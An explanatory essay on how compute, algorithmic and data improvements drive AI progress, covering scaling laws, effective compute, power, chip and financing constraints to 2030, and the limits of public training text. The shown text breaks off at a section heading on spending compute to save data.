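# Hardware, software and data as drivers of AI progress, and what they imply for AI timelines

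## What hardware, software and accessible inputs mean in AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved mainly through growth in three inputs: computing power, data, and the methods that turn the two into a working model. Computing power has grown the most visibly. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) starts with the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, a neural network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. Training it took about 700,000 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. Over the same decades, researchers also learned to get more out of each operation. Forecasters want to know how much of the improvement came from each source. The question is usually shortened to "hardware or software?", but both terms are ambiguous.

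### Training and what it costs

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm measures the error in its output, called the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token.

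*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of varied data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes this base model useful. Developers train it on curated examples of a task, reward the outputs that people prefer, or reward correct answers in areas such as mathematics and code. Since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This makes progress harder to measure, because public data on post-training compute are scarce.

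The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model, as opposed to the speed of a chip, which engineers state in FLOP per second. For a standard language model one can estimate the total by hand. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass that works out the adjustments costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore count about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is

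$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers also use compute to serve users and to try out ideas, which is called experiment compute. Experiment compute is not part of a finished model's training total, but it helps determine how fast methods improve.

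### Scaling laws

Compute gets so much attention because its effect on loss is unusually regular. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered within reasonable limits.

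In their fit, more compute reduces loss steadily but slowly. Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Later versions of the law usually add a floor, the loss that remains however much compute a developer adds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the general form as $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the floor.

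A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size: the best number of parameters grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the data only as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and disagreed. They fitted the formula

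$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

in which E is the unpredictability of text itself, the N term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the D term is the penalty for finite training. On their account parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute buys a model about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times the data, where Kaplan's rule would have made the model roughly 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times.

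They tested the claim with a model called Chinchilla, which gave the law its popular name. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, for about the same compute. The formula shows why this helps. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found an error in how Hoffmann's team had fitted the constants and re-estimated them as

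$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

For Gopher, the model-size penalty is about 0.05 and the data penalty is about 0.13, so Gopher was short of data. For Chinchilla, each penalty is about 0.08, which lowers the total excess over the floor from 0.18 to 0.16. Although this drop is small, Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

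Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two teams to Kaplan's small models and a training schedule that did not match the length of each run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also blames the small models, along with the fact that Kaplan did not count embedding parameters (the ones that represent the vocabulary). Applying those two choices to data simulated from Chinchilla's law gives an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. The exact form of the law is still unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws and mostly fits its test data with lower error than Chinchilla's formula.

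Bengio and colleagues call these scaling laws empirical regularities that may break down beyond the scales anyone has tried. The laws also predict loss, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. Forecasters therefore tend to replace loss with a measure of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score combining many benchmarks) or the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human).

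### Software progress and effective compute

Chinchilla beat Gopher on the same compute, so something other than compute had improved. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, illustrates this with the standard graph, where capability rises in a line against training compute on a logarithmic scale. Software progress is the leftward shift of that line when a better architecture or a cleaner dataset makes the same capability achievable with less compute.

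The size of the shift from an improvement is called its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have had to grow to get the same result without the improvement. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's was equivalent to multiplying compute by 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reads the same shift vertically, as an increase in capability at a fixed compute budget.

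If software efficiency S equals 1 in some base year and doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves, then

$$\text{effective compute} = S \times C.$$

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with software twice as efficient as in the base year counts as 2 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP.

Suppose that in one year training compute grows 4x and software efficiency 3x. Effective compute grows 12x. To say how much each factor supplied, it makes no sense to compare 4 with 3 directly, because the factors multiply. Their logarithms add, though:

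$$\log 12 = \log 4 + \log 3, \qquad \frac{\log 4}{\log 12} \approx 0.56, \qquad \frac{\log 3}{\log 12} \approx 0.44.$$

If compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x, compute doubles every 6 months, software efficiency about every 7.6 months, and effective compute, the product of the two, about every 3.3 months. On a log scale, compute supplies about 56% of the growth in effective compute and software about 44%. The 4x and 3x are round numbers for illustration, and published estimates of the software rate vary too much to settle on one.

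Ho and colleagues did this calculation for language models between 2014 and 2023. They extrapolated a gain of about 22,000x from better pre-training methods and compared it with a roughly 1,000,000x increase in physical compute. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain, which they round up to "slightly under two-thirds". When they instead estimated how much each factor had reduced prediction error, averaging over the possible orders in which to add the factors, compute's share was between 60% and 95%. The split therefore depends partly on how it is calculated. A log share compares how fast two inputs grew, but it doesn't show what would have happened if one of them had not grown.

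The picture also assumes that an improvement shifts the line by the same factor everywhere. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that some important innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the training run. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make an existing level of capability much cheaper to reach. But as Ho notes in his Epoch AI essay, it doesn't let a developer at the frontier go further with the same budget. Multiplying the frontier's compute by a gain from distillation would therefore overstate effective compute.

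### Two senses of "hardware"

In the narrow sense, hardware progress means better chips, as measured by price-performance, the FLOP a developer gets per dollar of hardware. In the broad sense, hardware-driven progress means any capability gain that comes from using more compute, whether the extra FLOP come from better chips, more spending or longer training runs.

Compute can grow faster than hardware improves because developers can also spend more on it. This is how Ho and colleagues can report both that algorithms improved substantially faster than hardware under Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) and that growth in compute contributed more to performance than algorithms did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts ten years of Moore's law at 32x, far below the 22,000x gain from algorithms. But physical compute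 grew about a millionfold, roughly 31,000 times more than Moore's law explains. Larger budgets account for much of that difference. As Henshall recounts, developers from about 2010 onwards found that models kept improving as they got bigger, and started paying for larger ones.

If chips contributed 32x, hardware in the narrow sense supplied about 15% of the log growth in effective compute over that period, compared with 58% in the broad sense. From here on, "hardware-driven" is used in the broad sense.

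"Software" has a similar problem. Many papers call the whole leftward shift "algorithmic progress", although better data can also cause it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. It is clearer to call the whole shift "software progress" and keep "algorithmic progress" for the part that comes from better methods and architectures.

### Which inputs money can buy

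A developer who wants more compute can rent or buy it, and one who wants more data can collect it, license it or pay people to produce it. In this sense compute and data are accessible inputs, though this is not an established term. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Supply can run short at any price, but more money still reliably gets a developer more of both inputs.

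A company can pay for researchers and experiment compute, but it can't buy a guaranteed doubling of software efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the rate of algorithmic improvement as depending on research labour and how much researchers have already discovered. Fuller versions of the model add experiment compute and help from AI systems. Past discoveries can make the next one harder, and they note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort. Competitors can copy a published method at little cost, whereas two companies can't train on the same chip at the same time.

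Data counts partly as hardware and partly as software. Its quantity behaves like hardware, because developers pay for more tokens and, since C ≈ 6ND, each extra token also adds to the cost of compute. Its quality counts as software. If a team filters out junk and reaches the same capability with fewer tokens, the curve moves left just as it would after a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Quality can also change the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues, whose constants imply a ratio of about 20, cite earlier work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data. The division isn't perfectly clean, since developers also pay a lot for good data, but classifying inputs by their effect on the curve at least keeps it consistent.

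### Why the split matters for dates

Transformative AI usually means AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution, though forecasters choose different milestones and their dates only make sense alongside them. Many forecasts estimate how much effective compute a milestone would need and then ask when developers will have it. If the requirement is R times today's level, and compute and software efficiency grow each year by factors of $g_C$ and $g_S$, the wait in years is

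$$T = \frac{\log R}{\log g_C + \log g_S}.$$

With the growth rates from the example above and an arbitrary R of 1,000, the wait is 2.8 years at the combined rate of 12x a year. It would be 5.0 years if software stopped improving and compute kept growing at 4x a year, and 6.3 years if compute stopped growing and software kept improving at 3x a year. A forecaster who knew only the combined rate couldn't calculate the wait in either of the slower cases.

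The distinction between hardware and software matters because they face different limits. Growth in compute depends on chip factories, electricity and investors' willingness to keep paying. Bengio and colleagues point out that if investment dried up, further gains would have to come more from algorithms. Software faces no such physical limit in the short run. Better software also reduces the compute needed for a capability, and once that falls far enough, many more groups can afford to build it. Software is also the input that AI systems might speed up by doing research.

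The 6.3-year case assumes that software would keep improving at 3x a year after compute stopped growing. But that rate might fall, because researchers need compute for experiments and scale-dependent innovations yield gains only as training runs get bigger. It might instead rise if AI systems took over much of the research.

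## How compute has grown and what limits it

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It has doubled every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000x. Epoch AI also fitted a trend to the ten largest models of each period since 2018 and found growth of 4.17x a year.

### Where the growth came from

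The compute that goes into a run is a product of four things:

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t,$$

where n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, u is utilisation (the fraction of that peak the chips actually deliver) and t is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI estimated the growth of three of these factors separately, with these results:

| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile |
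|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6x, slightly less than 4.17x. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, since chip counts and run lengths are known for partly different sets of models. For the models where all three factors are known, the product grows 4.27x a year. On a log scale, extra chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter.

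Improvements in utilisation add little to compute growth. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and engineers have slowly reduced the waiting. Epoch finds that utilisation improved by about 1.1x a year, but leaves this out of the main calculation because it is based on only 22 models. Including it would raise the product of the separate rates from 3.6x to 4.0x a year.

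A chip's speed depends partly on how many bits it uses to store each number. The H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8. In 2024, Epoch expected frontier developers to finish switching from 16 bits to 8 by 2030. Doubling the speed over six years amounts to growth of about 12% a year, and developers can't repeat the gain many times, because numbers with too few bits are too imprecise for training.

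One can also split the growth into spending and chip performance per dollar. Epoch currently estimates that the cost of a frontier training run rises 3.5x a year and that chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year. Together these imply 5.2x annual growth in compute, close to the observed 5x. On a log scale, spending accounts for about 76% of the growth and performance per dollar for 24%. The two estimates don't cover identical periods (the one for chips starts in 2023), but using Epoch's older estimate of 1.35x for performance per dollar only raises the spending share to 81%. Spending here includes longer runs, since renting a chip for twice as long costs twice as much.

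Price-performance also improves in jumps. Epoch AI finds that it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A growth rate measured over two or three years therefore depends a lot on where in the product cycle the measurement starts and ends.

### How a developer divides its compute

Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, which means running models for users, and $5 billion on compute for research and development. About $500 million of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models it never released.

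These figures are rough. They come from investor documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch also inferred part of the research figure. The documents gave $1 billion of research compute amortised over "multiple years", and Epoch assumed two years and doubled it. The cost of the largest final run, GPT-4.5, is uncertain too. Epoch estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $350 million.

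Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings to show a similar pattern at two Chinese developers. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than carefully prepared final runs do.

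According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half its compute for R&D and half for inference in 2025, whereas R&D had taken the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference.

A developer that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs could make those runs several times larger without buying more chips. It would have to run fewer experiments, which might slow its software progress. Training compute and total compute can therefore grow at different rates for some years, as happened with GPT-5.

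### GPT-5 and the turn to post-training

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, on this pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at coding, search and many other useful tasks.

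Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found it could improve its models more cheaply through post-training than through pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The reasoning models of late 2024 changed this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, with the same spending on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough, relies on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

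OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and post-training data to do so, and was under pressure from competitors whose models were better at coding. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore a poor example of progress without more hardware, because the final training run shrank while the compute for OpenAI's research as a whole grew.

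GPT-5 was also less exceptional than it looked. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have led to more than fifty times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period. Epoch's trend follows the models with the most compute, which were not always the most capable.

The shift to reinforcement learning let developers improve models for a time with little extra compute, but that can't last long if reinforcement learning compute keeps growing at its initial rate. One estimate that Epoch cites is that it grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months, and any further scaling then greatly increases total training compute. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Most of the work is generating attempts,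 and Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. As noted in the previous section, a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on an answer of 1,000 tokens, and ten times as much if it first writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning. If a billion people each asked for one of the longer answers every day, they would use as much compute in eleven days as it took to train GPT-4. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the commercial result as a Jevons paradox, in which efficiency makes each unit of compute cheaper, usage grows faster than the price falls, and the total bill goes up.

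FLOP are also a worse measure of running models than of training them, because generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x, while raw compute grew 2.6x.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would return to the old trend and use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check this, because most closed models released in 2026 have no public compute estimate. By May 2026, Epoch was describing its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. The largest training run it knows of is for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Evidence on more recent growth comes mostly from data centres, chip sales and company accounts.

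### The case for reaching 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing 4x a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. For each constraint, Epoch estimated the largest run that the available supply would allow:

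| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites linked | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because some steps have to happen in order. Each layer of the network needs the output of the one before it, and each update has to follow the previous one. A developer can process more text in parallel, but past a certain batch size this stops helping much, and adding chips no longer makes training finish sooner. Epoch expected power to run short first and chips second, though it deliberately did not consider whether anyone would be willing to pay.

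### Power

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needed up to 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient, the 8-bit format to double that gain, and runs to last 3 times longer, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

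No single site is close to that yet. The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt. Companies are getting there faster when all their sites are counted together. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts across its data centres at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. That would be more than enough for a 6-gigawatt run if the company could train across many sites and spare the capacity from its users. Training across sites has begun. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the team had to use several clusters for that model because no single one had enough compute available.

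The wider power supply also looks roughly on schedule. The 2024 analysis projected that power for AI data centres would grow from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023 to about 30 across the US by 2030, or 47% a year. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the overheads of servers and buildings. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which implies over 7 gigawatts there. That is slightly more than the projected growth rate implies for the end of 2025, though some of those chips were probably still waiting to be installed.

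### Chips and memory

An AI chip is a processor packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The 2024 analysis identified packaging and memory as the tightest constraints in the supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they were still the tightest in 2025, and the processors were not the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% by the spring of 2026.

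Supply is still growing fast. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double its output in the previous quarter. All the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. That stock tripled in 2025, and if it only doubled each year after that, it would reach 320 million by the end of 2029. Epoch had assumed that 100 million might be available for a single training run in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

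Demand has grown faster still. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though hardware normally gets cheaper with age. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about 6x in 2023, at the start of the boom, but has risen only about 2.5x a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

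### Time to build, and length of run

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a developer that wants one in late 2028 has to start in 2026. Power stations take longer to build. The most recent American plants of over 3 gigawatts took around five years. Companies can build several sites at once, but they can't respond to a sudden shortage within a year.

The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the ratio in Epoch's 2024 chip estimate holds, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 22 million H100-equivalents, or 15 times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would reach that level around the start of 2029. Known plans imply slower growth. Meta's Hyperion site should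 have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and if the record then doubled once a year, a single site would reach 22 million in the middle of 2030. The 2030 projection is still plausible, but it leaves little room for delay unless training is spread across several sites.

Developers can also run their chips for longer, though this is worthwhile only up to a point. Suppose a company wants a model ready on a given date. If it starts the run earlier, it gets more training time but has to commit to older chips and older algorithms. If the combined efficiency of chips and algorithms improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length t yields effective compute proportional to

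$$t\,e^{-gt},$$

which is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Run lengths among the largest language models have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach this cap around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing made up for it, losing that factor would cut growth in training compute from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up for it with more chips, which brings the problem back to money.

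### Capital

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. Axios puts the large cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at nearly $700 billion. Epoch's broader count of AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow.

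Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the financing of a $50 billion buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion to build five data centres. The chip maker Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the debt with that promise pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but most of the money came with a guarantee from a supplier that profits from the sale, and suppliers can guarantee only a limited amount of debt.

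### When growth is likely to slow

Frontier developers have been able to outgrow the rest of the industry because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, as in a scenario from Epoch's May 2026 analysis, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If Google, Meta and xAI grow as quickly, frontier developers will have to slow to the industry's growth rate sooner.

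After that, the leading developers can grow only as fast as total production, unless production speeds up. Capital spending has been rising about 70% a year, and price-performance has been improving 1.49x a year. Together these increase the amount of new compute about 2.5x a year, which matches the growth in chip sales. To sustain 4x growth, spending would have to rise about 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029, around 6% or 7% of world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically by then.

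Other analysts arrive at similar dates. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows, to estimate how far this would delay future capabilities. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly on a log scale, falling from 5x a year to between 1.5x and 1.7x, starting between 2027 and 2029.

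Epoch still writes on its dashboard that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. This conflicts less than it seems with the doubts from 2026, which are about who would pay. The 2024 analysis was about what is technically possible, and most of what companies have built since then supports it. Final training runs could also keep growing for a while after growth in total compute slows, if developers gave them a larger share of it.

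A developer's compute would keep growing even if its spending on new chips stopped rising. It would still add to its stock of chips each year until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. After that, its compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, which is about 1.5x a year on the current trend.

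## How much training data there is and how developers get more

A developer with more compute also needs more text to train on, though not in proportion. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters does best on about 20N tokens. Substituting N = D/20 into C ≈ 6ND gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

Suppose a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known training run, entirely for pre-training. The formula gives √(3.33 × 5 × 10²⁶) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³, or 41 trillion tokens, for a model of about 2 trillion parameters. Because the data needed grows with the square root of compute, it has to grow only about 2.2x a year when compute grows 5x a year. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens.

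Datasets have grown faster than the rule requires. Epoch AI estimates that those for language models grow 3.7x a year. One reason is overtraining, in which a developer trains a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Alibaba trained its April 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the rule recommends 4 trillion tokens for that much compute.

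### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put on the public web and when language models will have used all of it. They first estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Their revised version (2024) moved the median date to 2028. In the meantime, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

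The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. All three inputs are uncertain, and a simulation that allows for this gives a median of 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues made similar estimates for other stocks, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens:

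| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues assume that between 10% and 40% of the indexed web is good enough to train on, and that repeating this part multiplies its value by roughly 3 to 5. They estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate already includes repetition, so multiplying it by further passes would count the same gain twice.

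The demand forecast combines two projections with equal weight. One continues the historical growth of datasets, measured at 2.4x a year, from a base of about 10 trillion tokens. The other applies the square-root formula to projected compute. The median date for demand to reach supply is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. At the median date, the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Overtraining brings the date forward to 2027 if developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, and to 2025 if they use a hundred times as many.

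At the end of 2026, the 2028 date still looks reasonable. If the largest datasets had 41 trillion tokens in mid-2025 and grew 2.2x a year, they would reach the effective stock of 300 trillion around the start of 2028. If they instead grew 3.7x a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion, they would reach it about now. The slower path seems more likely, since developers have recently put much of their effort into post-training. But the leading companies don't publish their dataset sizes, and some of the public figures look odd. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, half the effective stock, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model that OpenAI released with it.

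If the text ran out, developers could still make progress by training bigger models on the same dataset. In the Chinchilla formula, this shrinks the model-size penalty towards zero but leaves the data penalty unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would improve models as much as about two more orders of magnitude of balanced scaling, after which progress would plateau.

### Repeating data

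The formula also assumes that every token is new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, extended it to repeated data by counting each further pass over the text as worth less than the last. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), their experiments showed that repeating text for up to about four passes was almost as good as using new text, that further passes gave useful gains up to about 16, and that there were no gains after 40.

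Under that law, extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. Later experiments contradict this. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that heavy repetition makes loss rise, because the model starts to memorise its training text. They keep the Chinchilla formula and add a penalty. In its simplest form, for R passes over U unique tokens,

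$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where P measures how easily the model overfits. The last term grows with N, so a bigger model tolerates fewer passes over the same text. They tested a fuller version of the law by training the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Muennighoff's law chose 950 million parameters and 7 passes. Theirs chose 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and it predicted held-out text better (a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3, where lower is better).

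Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five passes at about 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Five passes are then worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 passes over fresh text, and ten are worth 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. These values are close to the range of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. However, the largest model used for these estimates had 361 million parameters, so applying them to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

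### Spending compute to save data

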